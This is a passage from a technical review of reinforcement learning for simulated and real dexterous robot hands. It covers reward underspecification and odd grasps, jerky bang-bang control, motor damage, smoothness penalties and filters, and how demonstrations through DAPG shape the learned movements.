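Rajeswaran and colleagues blame the odd movements on the difficulty of turning human intuition about good strategies into a reward. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, because they left how the hand should move out of the reward and didn't test an attempt to include it, though a penalty for bending the wrist would take one line of code.

A useful penalty is harder to design. To outweigh a gain of ten steps on relocate, a posture term would have to subtract 300 points for an unnatural hand posture, or 1.5 per step over 200 steps. That per-step penalty is larger than the reward of 1 for lifting the ball, so a policy early in training whose first successful grasp was untidy would score higher by leaving the ball on the table. If the penalty is much smaller, a slightly faster movement cancels it out. The designer also has to define good posture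 for every stage of the task, since picking up a hammer and swinging it require different wrist angles. The claim is therefore plausible, though the experiment didn't test it.

Perhaps a program could infer the reward from recordings of people instead. However, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited recordings of perfect behaviour are compatible with many different rewards. One reason is that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so recordings of those policies can't reveal whether the reward includes it.

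The ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining rewards lead to the same behaviour in the setting where the designer will use them, but it can cause trouble when the setting changes. Suppose people always pick up the ball with the thumb, index and middle fingers, perhaps because the grip is secure, takes little effort or looks normal. With a human hand, any of these reasons would lead to the same recordings. On a robot hand with an unusually mobile little finger, the most secure grip may be a different one, and the designer can't tell from the recordings whether the robot should use it.

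A designer who only wants the hand to move like the recordings can avoid this problem by copying the actions, without inferring any reward.

### Is an odd grasp a fault at all?

A reward is underspecified only relative to a set A of acceptable policies, so the argument so far assumes that someone objects to the odd movements. One could argue that the hand has completed the task if the ball reaches the target or the nail goes in, and that preferring human-like motion is only a matter of taste. For a person who accepts every successful policy, the tied grips on relocate are no problem.

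Robot hands differ from human ones, so the best way to use them may look strange, and insisting on human movement could make a robot worse at its task. Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that should walk fast. Rewarding it for a human-like gait might prevent it from discovering a faster one.

But an odd movement can also be a sign of a practical fault that the training conditions hide. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested a relocate policy, trained from scratch on a single ball, on balls of different mass and size. The policy had adapted too closely to the original ball and could not handle the others. When training uses only one ball, a grip that barely holds it earns the same return as a firm one.

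This doesn't prove that the odd grips caused the failures. Rajeswaran and colleagues did not check whether attempts with strange postures failed more often, and a natural-looking grip trained on one ball might have been just as fragile. If the problem is fragility, the designer could leave the reward alone and vary the ball during training, so that weak grips fail and lose their bonuses. When Rajeswaran and colleagues tried this, a hand learning from scratch with the dense reward did not master the varied balls in about the time it had needed to master a single ball.

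Varied training would also not correct a finger that sticks out without touching the ball, because the finger's position doesn't affect success with any ball and so doesn't change the return. The extended finger may not matter in a closed factory cell, but in a home or a hospital people have to watch the hand, predict what it will do next and perhaps take an object from it.

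## Why are the movements jerky, and do penalties make them safe for hardware?

Rajeswaran and colleagues reported noisy, erratic hand movements as well as odd grasps. These are separate faults. A posture is a set of joint angles q at one moment. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, the third derivative d³q/dt³, so it depends only on how the angles change over time. A hand can therefore have an odd posture without any jerk, as when it holds a hammer still by its head, or have a lot of jerk while trembling around a perfect grip.

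Researchers often measure jitter in the commands instead of jerk in the joints. *LAMP* (2026), which presents a method for training a real robot hand, uses the average size of

a_{t+2} − 2a_{t+1} + a_t

where a_t is the list of joint angles commanded at step t. This quantity is zero when a command rises steadily and large when it keeps reversing. Rajeswaran and colleagues gave no such figure for the Adroit hands, so the explanations below rest on theory and on experiments with other robots.

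### Why full force pays

Take a single joint that starts at rest and has to turn through an angle D and stop. The command is its acceleration, which can take any value between −U and U at no cost, and the reward is higher the sooner the joint arrives. The fastest solution is to accelerate at U for half the time and brake at −U for the other half. The joint covers half the angle in each phase, so

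D = U·T²/4, which gives T = 2√(D/U)

With D = 1 radian and U = 25 radians per second squared, the movement takes 0.40 seconds. A gentler start or stop would make it take longer. At the midpoint, the acceleration switches instantly from U to −U, so in the ideal case the jerk there is infinite. Control that jumps between the two limits like this is called bang-bang control.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, show that the same thing happens in a much wider class of problems. Suppose the state s changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, where a is a command between −1 and 1, and the reward is r(s) − c(a), where c is the cost of the command. A standard result of control theory, Pontryagin's maximum principle, states that the best command at each moment maximises

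r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a)

where p measures how much a small change in the state is worth for the rest of the movement. If commands cost nothing, the only part that depends on a is (p·g)a. This is a straight line, and a straight line over an interval is highest at one end. The best command is therefore 1 when p·g is positive and −1 when it is negative.

Adding a penalty c changes the best command. With c = |a|, the best command is zero when p·g is small and still at a limit when p·g is large. With c = wa², the expression becomes a curve that peaks at a = p·g/(2w), so the best command changes gradually with p·g and reaches a limit only when p·g is large.

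The Adroit hand receives target angles rather than accelerations, but its actuators pull harder the further a joint is from its target, so the argument should still hold approximately. The speed penalties in the hammer and door rewards don't change it, because joint velocity is part of the state. These penalties therefore belong to r(s) and leave the expression linear in a. They make fast movement slightly less worthwhile but don't directly penalize abrupt commands.

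When p·g is zero, the line is flat and the principle doesn't determine the command. This is roughly the case for a finger that touches nothing during the relocate task, so the finger can twitch without affecting the return. The Adroit rewards are therefore misspecified where abrupt commands save time, and underspecified where a joint has no effect on the task.

Seyde and colleagues tested the theory on simulated tasks such as walking and balancing a pole, restricting four learning algorithms to the minimum and maximum commands. The restricted policies generally did about as well as the ordinary ones, which on several tasks were already choosing mostly extreme commands. None of the tasks involved a many-fingered hand, where a steady grip may need intermediate commands, so the experiments don't show how often the Adroit hands were driven by mostly extreme commands.

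Learned policies can also be jerky when jerkiness isn't optimal. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, built a tracking task in which the next position is the current position plus the action, so the ideal action is the remaining distance to the goal. The trained policies instead took close to a full step in one direction or the other, so they oscillated around the goal. The researchers suspect that this behavior forms early and that further training fails to correct it.

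### Noise that starts afresh at every step

The random variation that the policy gradient relies on adds to the jerkiness. At each step the program typically adds noise to the policy's preferred command μ(s):

a = μ(s) + σε

The noise ε is independent across joints and steps, so the noise alone gives the change from one command to the next a standard deviation of √2·σ. It gives the second difference that *LAMP* uses a standard deviation of √6·σ, or about 2.4σ. The hand therefore shakes throughout training even if μ is perfectly smooth.

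The algorithm measures the return while exploration noise shakes the hand, so it probably favours movements that still work under shaking, such as a hard squeeze over a light touch. It may also favour commands far beyond a joint's limit, because the simulator cuts them back to the limit whatever the noise adds. A tremor in the mean action μ that is much smaller than the noise hardly changes the return, so training does little to remove it. Switching the noise off after training stops the random shaking but leaves these learned behaviours in place.

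One remedy is to let the noise drift instead of drawing it afresh:

ε_t = ρ·ε_{t−1} + √(1 − ρ²)·ξ_t

Here ξ_t is the fresh noise and ρ sets how much of the old noise persists. The overall spread stays the same, but with ρ = 0.9 the typical change between steps is about a third as large as with independent noise. In *EigenDEXplore*, Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026) coordinate noise across the joints of a hand but still draw it independently at each step. They name noise correlated over time as a natural extension of their method.

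### Why human movements are smoother

Theories of human movement explain its smoothness by costs that the Adroit rewards leave out or weight lightly. Flash and Hogan (1985), in *The Coordination of Arm Movements*, proposed that people reach in the way that minimises the total squared jerk over the movement. For a movement of size D and duration T that starts and ends at rest, the solution is

q(t) = D·(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), with τ = t/T

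The speed rises and falls in a symmetrical bell shape, much as it does in real reaching. The peak acceleration is 5.77·D/T², so the joint in the earlier example would need 0.48 seconds instead of 0.40, or 20 percent longer, to make this movement within the same acceleration limit. If the whole relocate movement slowed by the same proportion, the ball would arrive at step 60 instead of step 50, and the hand would lose about 300 points.

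The minimum-jerk rule describes reaching well but doesn't explain why the nervous system would minimize jerk. In *Signal-Dependent Noise Determines Motor Planning*, Harris and Wolpert (1998) argued that smooth movements land more accurately because the noise in a muscle command grows with the size of the command, and abrupt movements need large commands. In the formula above, however, exploration noise has the same σ for large and small commands, so the simulated hand loses no accuracy by using full force.

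Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *Optimal Feedback Control as a Theory of Motor Coordination*, combined accuracy with a penalty on effort. In their theory, people correct only the deviations that interfere with the task. A policy that ignores an idle finger behaves similarly, but the effort penalty gives people a reason to relax the finger instead of twitching it, and the Adroit rewards contain no such penalty.

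### What breaks on a real hand

Jerky movement could harm a robot in several ways. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. A motor that keeps reversing at full torque therefore heats up even if the joint makes no net movement. Sudden reversals also load the gears or tendons, and a fast finger can hit its end stop or another finger. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) lists jerky actuation and self-collision as possible causes of damage, but this is a general warning rather than a measured result.

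In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) give the clearest record of damage under a learned policy. They trained policies in simulation to turn a cube and ran them on a real Allegro Hand, which has four fingers and 16 joints. The ribbon cables along the fingers broke or burned, and smoke once came out of the hand. The researchers had to replace cables, tighten screws and rest the hand for a few hours after every 10 to 15 trials. They ran most of their experiments with a worn-out thumb that had a loose wire.

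This happened even though a filter smoothed the commands and, in their words, made the policies "very gentle". They also say they have no rigorous experiments behind these observations, so their experience shows that a learned policy can wear out a fragile hand, but not that jerk was the cause. Andrychowicz and colleagues reported which wrist joint broke most often on OpenAI's hand but did not isolate the reason.

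A scripted test provides better evidence that fast reversals cause heat. In *LEAP Hand* (2023), researchers strapped a 25-gram plush die to a finger, adding almost no load, and moved one joint up and down five times a second for an hour. An Allegro Hand began to fail after 15 minutes and then missed one grasp in three because its motor had overheated. The LEAP Hand, a cheaper design introduced in the paper, kept working.

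Slower movements caused less trouble in other tests:

- The hand in *ORCA* (2025) grasped a plush animal every four seconds for 2.5 hours, or 2,250 times, without breaking or overheating. It had fans to cool its motors.
- The hand in *Ruka-v2* (2026) ran for five hours without any motor exceeding its safe temperature.

These were also scripted movements on different hardware, so they can't show how much of the difference came from speed.

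Some damage depends more on how a hand is built. *ISyHand* (2025) notes that exposed motor wires can snag and break, or degrade as the fingers twist them. *All the Feels* (2022) reports three motor failures, a broken printed part and worn wires with its hand design, although one copy ran for more than 400 hours without a breakage.

None of these tests ran a jerky policy and a smooth one on the same hand and compared the damage. The closest comparison is from a drone, where Mysore and colleagues found that oscillating commands from an earlier learned controller could overheat the motors, and that their smoother controller used almost 80 percent less power. Smoother commands would probably have a similar effect on a hand's motors, but the saving may be much smaller because a drone's propellers spin continuously.

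### Penalties on effort and change

Designers often add the missing costs to the reward. Common terms are

−w₁‖τ‖² for torque, −w₂ Σ|τᵢq̇ᵢ| for energy use, and −w₃‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² for changes of action

where τ is now the torque at the joints, q̇ their speed, and the weights w set how much each term matters. In their own reward, Handa and colleagues penalised the square of the action, of the joint velocities and of the change in the joint targets, the last with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 targets jump by 0.5 radians in one step, that term costs 1 point. Spreading the same change over ten steps costs 0.1 points in total, because squaring punishes one large jump more than many small ones. For comparison, the term for turning the cube towards its target is worth between about 0.3 and 5 points per step, and reaching the target earns 250.

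Penalty weights are hard to set for the same reason as the weight on a posture term. If they are too small, they have little effect, and if they are too large, the policy stops attempting the task. When Seyde and colleagues combined a sparse reward with large penalties on actions, ordinary policies failed to learn two of the tasks and learned only to avoid the penalty. In a less severe set-up with a simulated four-legged robot, penalties made the commands smoother but could lower the running score. Torque and energy penalties have also reduced success in simulated two-handed tasks.

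*Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested a penalty on impacts, using a simulated and a real Shadow hand with a single block. Even in this simple setting, most approaches had trouble learning to be gentle.

Mysore and colleagues tried to avoid the reward altogether. Their method, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), subtracts two terms from the quantity that the policy update maximises:

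J_CAPS = J − λ_T·‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S·‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

J is the usual objective and π(s) is the policy's action in state s. The first penalty discourages different actions at successive steps. The second discourages different actions in s_t and a slightly disturbed state s̄_t, so that sensor noise doesn't cause abrupt changes in the command. The algorithm can calculate how each weight in the network affects these penalties, whereas it has to estimate the effect of a reward from experience.

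They trained 11 policies for each combination of task and algorithm. Their jitter measure gives more weight to higher frequencies in the command, and lower values mean smoother control:

| Task and algorithm | Jitter, without → with CAPS | Reward, without → with CAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, DDPG | 47.6 → 7.1 | −146 → −188 |
| Lunar lander, TD3 | 37.9 → 16.7 | 271 → 270 |
| Two-joint arm, PPO | 4.5 → 3.4 | −4.4 → −4.7 |
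| Four-legged "ant", PPO | 6.1 → 1.6 | 3,735 → 4,257 |

CAPS lowered average jitter in all 16 combinations tested, but its effect on reward varied. Reward fell on the pendulum task because the smoother policy took longer to reach its goal, the same trade-off as in the Adroit tasks. Average reward rose on the ant task, but this result is less informative because individual runs differed by around 1,000 points. According to *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the penalty on successive actions had more influence than the one on disturbed states.

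These tests did not include a hand. A hand may also need to change its command suddenly when a finger touches an object, and CAPS would penalise that useful reaction along with the tremor.

### Filters and protected joints

A filter leaves the policy's commands alone and smooths them on their way to the motors. Handa and colleagues used a moving average:

u_t = α·a_t + (1 − α)·u_{t−1}

where a_t is the policy's command and u_t is what the joints receive. They reduced α from 0.2 to 0.15 during training and got their best results on the real hand with 0.1. At that setting, a command that flips between its limits at every step moves the filtered target by only about 5 percent as much. The price is delay. At 30 commands a second, the filtered target needs about 0.22 seconds to cover half of a sudden change.

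The researchers chose a filter setting of 0.1 to balance agility and stability, which kept the hand from breaking and its motor cables from burning. Mysore and colleagues, by contrast, found that filters behaved inconsistently with neural-network controllers. One likely reason for the difference is that the hand's policy was trained with a filter in place, so it could learn to allow for the delay the filter causes.

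A geometric fabric is a more elaborate layer between the policy and the robot. The policy's commands push a simulated, smoothly moving system instead of going directly to the motors, and other forces push that system away from joint limits and collisions. *Geometric Fabrics* (Van Wyk et al., 2024) reports that this makes the policy's commands safe for real robots even when they are close to bang-bang, switching between extremes.

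*ADEPT* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a layer for arms with many-fingered hands. On the Allegro system, each command can set a joint's target at most 0.1 radians from its current position in the fabric. The repulsion from a joint limit grows steeply as the joint approaches it, and the layer detects possible collisions using 31 spheres that approximate the robot's shape. It also caps jerk and limits the acceleration of each finger joint to 22.5 radians per second squared.

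### Does smoother motion bring more success?

Measurements on real hands are scarce, and their results are mixed. The *LAMP* experiments used a hand with six joints to place a bottle, open a drawer, pull a tissue and assemble a box. Policies that commanded the joints directly produced frequent bursts of jitter and succeeded in 5 percent of attempts after imitation learning and about 4 percent after further reinforcement learning. Policies that used a compact set of hand movements learned from demonstrations were smoother, and succeeded in 56 percent of attempts after imitation learning and 99 percent after reinforcement learning.

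Jitter probably explains part of this gap, since a small jump in a finger can break contact and drop the object. But the compact commands also made the tasks easier to learn. The rewards were sparse and the policies started from demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show what smoothing would do for a hand trained from scratch on shaped rewards.

Handa and colleagues observed the opposite pattern. They compared policies trained with hand-picked variation in the simulated physics with policies trained with variation that a program widened automatically. The best policy with hand-picked variation looked slightly smoother and more natural, but on the real hand it averaged 10 to 15 successful turns in a row, depending on the day, while the other kind averaged 21 to 28. The judgment about smoothness was informal, but it counts against the idea that more varied physics alone makes movement more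 natural.

### A smooth movement with a strange grip

Suppose two hands make the same movement, except that one keeps a finger bent 30 degrees further throughout. Their joint angles differ by a constant, so their velocities, accelerations and jerks are identical. A penalty on changes in the command is therefore the same for both. A torque penalty might differ if one posture takes more effort to hold, but the posture that takes the least effort on a robot may not look normal to a person.

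In the *ADEPT* experiments, Lee and colleagues trained policies to pick up a peg and insert it in a hole. The policies that learned from scratch gripped the peg with only the index and little fingers, or curled their fingers to the extreme with a single finger wrapped around it. They used the same commands as the other policies, so they presumably worked through the same layer that limits jerk and protects the joints. The researchers didn't publish jerk measurements, but they state that natural and unnatural grasps can both satisfy the insertion reward.

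Policies that had first practised moving 16 simple shapes to different poses wrapped several fingers around the peg instead. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the better starting point that practice provides. The practice reward may also have encouraged these natural grips, because it rewarded moving the object towards its goal only while the thumb and at least one other finger each pressed with more than 1 newton. A grip with the index and little fingers alone would have received none of that reward. The insertion reward had no such condition, and the researchers didn't test practice without it.

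Limiting the joints' range of motion, another hardware measure, can also affect posture. Gupta and colleagues point out that SimToolReal, the tool-handling system of Kedia and colleagues, restricted how far the fingers could spread sideways. When they retrained a similar policy with the full range and ordinary noise, the real hand usually held a tool by pressing it with the middle fingertip against the backs of the two neighbouring fingers. Those surfaces have little friction, so the tools tended to slip.

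The narrower range may have kept the original policy away from this grip, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test that, and their policy had only half as much training. Joint limits can also exclude only angles that are never useful, so they can't make the hand hold a hammer by its handle if gripping the head uses angles that are normal for another object.

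## How do demonstrations enter the policy gradient, and what did they change?

Smoothness penalties and filters can reduce jerky hand motion, but they don't determine where the hand holds a hammer. A recording of a person using the hammer shows where to hold it, without anyone having to express the grip as a formula. Rajeswaran and colleagues use such recordings twice in their training method, demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG). The recordings first initialize the policy, and then, during reinforcement learning, they pull it towards the recorded actions with a strength that fades over time.

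### Twenty-five recordings per task

People often teach a robot arm by moving it through the task by hand. This is impractical for a robot hand with 24 joints, so Rajeswaran and colleagues recorded people in virtual reality instead. The demonstrator wore a CyberGlove III to measure the finger joints, a tracker to follow the base of the hand, and a headset to show the simulated scene in 3D. Because the objects existed only in the simulator, it could log every state and action directly.

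Each task had only 25 successful demonstrations. The relocate recordings total fewer than 10,000 steps, or about 100 seconds of movement if a 200-step attempt lasts two seconds.

They also added random noise of up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the actuators at each step. A policy that copies perfect recordings learns only what to do on the recorded path, so a small error takes it to a state no recording contains, where it is likely to make a bigger one. With the noise, the recordings also cover states slightly off the path.

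The pen demonstrations are the exception because they probably came from a policy trained on a shaped reward, not from people. Later descriptions leave this out. Radosavovic, Wang and colleagues (2020) write in *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* that the demonstrations for all four tasks came from the headset and glove. Robohub's post about the group's work, *Dexterous manipulation with reinforcement learning* (2018), says the same. The code repository *hand_dapg* and Farama's dataset page *Pen* also describe the recordings as human. The original paper's account is the most credible because it is the most specific and gives a reason. The pen results can therefore show that copying a successful policy speeds up training, but not that copying human movement does.

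### A starting point that usually fails

DAPG begins with behaviour cloning, which adjusts the policy so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible:

maximise Σ ln π(a|s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a

If the noise around the policy's preferred action μ(s) is normally distributed, with the same spread σ for every joint, then

ln π(a|s) = −‖a − μ(s)‖² / (2σ²) + a term that does not depend on μ

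so cloning amounts to minimising the squared difference between the policy's preferred joint angles and the recorded ones.

The cloned policies usually failed. On the hammer task, the cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but rarely swung it close to the nail. Each stage of the task starts where the previous one ended, so errors accumulate, and 25 recordings don't show how to recover from them.

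But a poor clone can still make a sparse reward usable. Even if it succeeds only once in 50 attempts, a batch of 200 will contain about four successes, and the algorithm can make the actions that led to them more likely.

### The fading pull

After cloning, DAPG runs the natural policy gradient with an extra term. Before the usual rescaling, the update is

g = Σ_policy ∇ln π(a|s)·A(s, a) + Σ_demos ∇ln π(a|s)·w

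The first sum is the usual policy gradient. The second covers the recorded steps, so cloning continues during reinforcement learning. This matters for tasks with several stages: once the hand has learned to pick up the hammer reliably, for example, the part of the recordings that shows the swing becomes useful again.

The ideal weight w for a recorded action would be its own advantage under the current policy, but calculating that requires extra attempts or further assumptions. Rajeswaran and colleagues used a rule of thumb instead:

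w = λ₀ · λ₁ᵏ · max A, with λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0.95

Here k is the training round and max A is the largest advantage in the current batch. At the start, every recorded action has a tenth of the weight of the best action the policy has just tried. The factor λ₁ᵏ halves about every 13.5 rounds. The relocate policy reaches 90 percent success at round 52, when the factor has fallen to 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.07 and a recorded action has 0.7 percent of the weight of the best new one.

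The demonstration term can still have some effect. Advantages in a batch are positive for some actions and negative for others, so their contributions partly cancel, while the weights on the recorded actions always have the same sign. The formula for ln π also shows that the pull on μ(s) is proportional to a − μ(s), so it grows as the policy departs from the recording. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) compares the term to a reward for tracking a recorded trajectory. The comparison is helpful but loose, because the term acts only at the recorded states and eventually vanishes, whereas a tracking reward would keep penalising the hand wherever it went.

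Rajeswaran and colleagues found that performance was not very sensitive to the two λ values, but Radosavovic and colleagues got worse results on relocate when the weight was too small or too large. They also found that letting the term fade, with λ₁ = 0.99, worked considerably better than keeping it constant. They conclude that demonstrations help early exploration but start to hurt once the policy surpasses them. Their tests used a variant of DAPG that has to infer the recorded actions, which may account for some of the disagreement.

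### What keeps the movement human-like afterwards?

The sparse reward doesn't depend on the grip, and by round 52 the demonstrations have little influence on the gradient. Yet the hands in the DAPG video still move in a way that the researchers call human-like. The most likely explanation is that nothing in training favors a different grip. When two grips earn the same return, training tends to keep the one it started with, and behavior cloning starts it with a human-like grip.

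This holds only where the reward is underspecified. If a different way of moving earns a higher reward, the policy should drift towards it as the influence of the demonstrations fades. Speed is a good test because the reward favours it, and the DAPG project's expert recordings of relocate are indeed much faster than the human ones. *MoDem* (2022), which presents a method that learns from only five demonstrations, gives similar evidence for door and hammer. It relaxed the strict success conditions because fewer than five of the human demonstrations met them within 200 steps on door and 250 on hammer. A policy that moved at human speed would therefore fail the strict conditions most of the time.

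So reinforcement learning changed the timing, which affects the reward, and apparently did not change the grips. The timing was measured, but the evidence about the grips is only the researchers' impression of a video.

An experiment with another hand suggests that starting from a cloned policy matters more than DAPG's fading imitation term. In *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy*, Arunachalam, Silwal and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated Allegro Hand to flip a block, spin a knob and rotate a cube, with ten demonstrations per task. They compared DAPG with plain reinforcement learning that started from a cloned policy and had no imitation term. The two methods gave similar results, and both produced much smoother motion than training from scratch.

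The learned movements differed from the demonstrated ones. The demonstrators had kept the cube on the palm and pushed it round with the thumb and last finger, but the trained policy could pick it up and turn it between two fingers. The policies were also smoother than the demonstrations, which had abrupt starts and stops. In this case, the demonstrations seem to have led the policy to a range of sensible movements, including one that nobody had demonstrated.

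It isn't clear how long the effect lasts. If training continued for thousands of rounds after the imitation term vanished, random drift or a small reward for speed could bring back odd postures. Rajeswaran and colleagues don't report testing this.

### How much faster was it?

The main table of the DAPG paper compares the training needed to reach 90 percent success. The last column below adds the share of the initial imitation factor remaining at that point.

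| Task | DAPG, sparse reward | From scratch, dense reward | Ratio | Imitation factor left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate | 5.77 robot hours | 98 robot hours | 17 | 7% |
| Hammer | 6.1 | 50 | 8 | 6% |
| Door | 4.67 | 16.2 | 3.5 | 12% |
| Pen | 3.33 | 96 | 29 | 21% |

The paper's text does not quite match these figures. It reports a speed-up of almost 30 times for relocate, but the table gives 17 for relocate and 29 for pen. The conclusion gives a training time of under 5 hours, but relocate and hammer both took longer.

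The pen's ratio of 29 is also the least meaningful, because its demonstrations came from a policy that had already learned the task on a dense reward, and the 3.33 hours exclude that policy's training. If that training took about as long as the from-scratch policy's in the table, the demonstrations saved no time. People also spent time recording the demonstrations for the other tasks, but each recording lasted only a few seconds.

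A cleaner comparison for learning speed is between the sparse reward with and without demonstrations. Adding demonstrations cut the learning time for pen from 322 hours to 3.33. Relocate, hammer and door, which never succeeded without demonstrations, took about five or six hours with them.

### DDPGfD, the earlier rival

Rajeswaran and colleagues also compared DAPG with DDPGfD (DDPG from demonstrations), which uses recordings differently. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues, 2017) built DDPGfD on DDPG, the algorithm that failed on the Adroit tasks even with dense rewards. DDPG trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return Q(s, a) that follows an action, and shifts the policy towards actions with a high predicted return. It learns from a replay buffer of past steps, which need not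 come from the current policy.

DDPGfD loads the demonstrations into the replay buffer before training and never deletes them. It picks steps to learn from according to a priority

p = δ² + λ₃·|∇ₐQ|² + ε + ε_D

where δ is the critic's last prediction error on that step and the second term reflects how strongly the step would change the policy. The small constant ε gives every step some chance of selection, and ε_D raises the chance for demonstrations. The method also learns from rewards summed over several steps, so that a rare success affects the predictions for earlier steps sooner.

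In DDPGfD, the critic learns from the demonstrations which actions lead to success. The policy gets no direct reward for copying a person, so it can pick up any human style only through the critic.

Vecerik and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that inserts objects such as a peg, a hard drive and a plastic clip. They ran sparse and shaped rewards both with and without demonstrations, which separated the effects of reward and demonstrations in a way the DAPG experiment did not. With demonstrations, the sparse reward worked nearly as well as the shaped one, and both beat the shaped reward without demonstrations. The policies usually needed a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrators, so here too reinforcement learning sped up the movement. But the object was fixed to the gripper, so there was no grasp to judge.

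On the Adroit tasks with sparse rewards, DAPG began succeeding long before DDPGfD showed any progress. This doesn't prove that demonstrations are better used in an imitation term than in a replay buffer, because the underlying algorithms also differ.

### Was it the demonstrations or the reward?

In the DAPG experiment, the hands that moved well were trained with demonstrations and a sparse reward, while those that moved oddly had a dense reward and no demonstrations. Because both the reward and the use of demonstrations changed, the experiment alone can't show which change improved the movement. Perhaps the shaping terms caused the odd grasps, and removing them was enough.

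The hammer task gives some reason to doubt this. According to the project's *dapg supplementary materials*, its "sparse" reward already contained the bonuses for driving in the nail and a penalty of 10 times the nail's distance from its goal. All of these stay constant until something moves the nail, so they offer no guidance early in training. The shaped version added only three terms:

- −0.1 × the distance from palm to nail
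- −0.1 × the norm of the hand's joint velocities
- +2 when the hammer is more than 4 centimetres up

The version without the speed penalty produced better movement, even though the penalty should have made the hand calmer. The distance term is as weak as its counterpart in the current reward. The extra terms are therefore unlikely to explain the odd hammer grasps through their contribution to the return.

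These terms differ from the current documentation, which uses the palm's distance to the hammer and a speed coefficient of 0.01, so it is unclear which version the published runs used. The supplement and the 2020 appendix both set the threshold for the 75-point bonus at 10 centimetres, so the appendix's figure may have been copied from the original project rather than misprinted.

Later experiments separate the two factors better, because they kept a dense reward and changed only whether there were demonstrations:

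| Experiment | Reward without demonstrations | Reward with demonstrations | Movement with demonstrations, in the researchers' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajeswaran and colleagues | Dense | Sparse | More human-like |
| Radosavovic and colleagues | Probably dense | Probably dense | Much more realistic |
| Arunachalam and colleagues | Dense | Dense | Smoother, "human-like" |
| Zhu and colleagues | Dense | Apparently the same | More gentle and legible |

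Radosavovic and colleagues repeated the comparison on the four Adroit tasks. They don't specify the reward, but they probably used the dense one, because their from-scratch policy did well on hammer, which never happened with the sparse reward in the original study.

The knob task of Arunachalam and colleagues is the clearest example. Policies trained from scratch solved it as well as DAPG did, but they moved the middle and last fingers in extreme, random ways that happened to turn the knob. With the same reward and some demonstrations, the hand turned it smoothly. The reward depended only on how far the object was from its target pose, so it was evidently compatible with both kinds of motion.

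This evidence points to the demonstrations as the cause of the change in movement. It also suggests that the dense rewards did not strongly favour one manner of movement over another, at least on these tasks. If erratic movement had earned much more reward, the policies that were initialised by behaviour cloning and then trained without an imitation term should have drifted towards it.

The three later judgments are as informal as the original one, because the researchers watched their own videos and knew which policy was which. Rajeswaran and colleagues had already trained pen policies from scratch on both the sparse and the dense reward, so they could have shown whether shaping itself affects the motion by describing how each policy moved.

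### Did human strategies make the hand more robust?

When Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the ball's mass and size, the DAPG policy performed significantly better than the one trained from scratch. DAPG also learned the task when the balls varied during training, which training from scratch had not achieved in comparable time, and its policy became even more robust. The researchers attribute the difference to human strategies, which tend to work on many objects.

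That is plausible, since a person's grip usually has some margin for error, but the experiment allows other explanations. The noise in the demonstrations may have taught the clone to tolerate disturbances. DAPG also reached 90 percent after 52 rounds with the one ball, compared with 880 when trained from scratch, so it had much less time to overfit to that ball. The researchers didn't test DAPG without the noise or compare policies after equal training.

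Zhu and colleagues trained a real three-fingered robot claw to turn a valve, then changed the valve's starting angle and injected noise into the robot's observations and actions. The DAPG policy handled new starting angles better than the policy trained from scratch, but it became less robust as the noise increased. Demonstrations don't seem to make a policy robust to every kind of change.

### From simulation to real hands

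The claw has nine joints and cost less than $2,500 to build. Zhu and colleagues could guide its fingers directly, so they didn't need a glove or virtual reality. They recorded 20 demonstrations per task, which they describe as slow and suboptimal. They trained the policy on the hardware until it succeeded in ten out of ten attempts.

| Task | From scratch | DAPG |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a valve by 180° | 7.4 hours | 3.0 hours |
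| Flip a box | 4.1 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Open a door | 15.6 hours | Not reported |

The savings are much smaller than those on relocate or pen in simulation. One reason is that these tasks were easy enough to learn from scratch in a few hours. Door opening, the hardest of the three tasks and the one where demonstrations could have helped most, has no DAPG result.

Zhu and colleagues found the DAPG movements gentler and easier for people to interpret. This supports the simulated results, but a three-fingered claw can't have a human grasp in the ordinary sense. The demonstrators also moved the claw's fingers instead of performing the task with their own hands. Presumably, only the pace and order of the movements carried over.

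The researchers also tried penalising speed in a simulated valve task. The penalty made operation smoother but slowed learning because it also discouraged exploration. They left it out on the real claw and still got safe behaviour. Demonstrations didn't remove the practical problems of training on hardware. According to the Robohub post, exploratory movements often heated the hands so quickly that training had to pause, and the group had to build a mechanism to reset the objects after each attempt.

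### Cheaper ways to record a hand

A CyberGlove III costs around $13,000. Jain, Abbess and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor*, replaced it with a LeapMotion, a $90 device that tracks the hand with two cameras. Its recordings were worse because it missed one joint in the thumb and one in the little finger, sometimes recorded separate fingers as moving together, and produced jittery readings.

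DAPG eventually succeeded in 98.1 percent of relocate attempts when trained with 25 LeapMotion demonstrations, and in 99.0 percent with 25 from the glove. The cheaper LeapMotion required almost 600 rounds of training, compared with about 200 for the glove. For a simulated hand, the savings on the sensor are probably worth the extra training.

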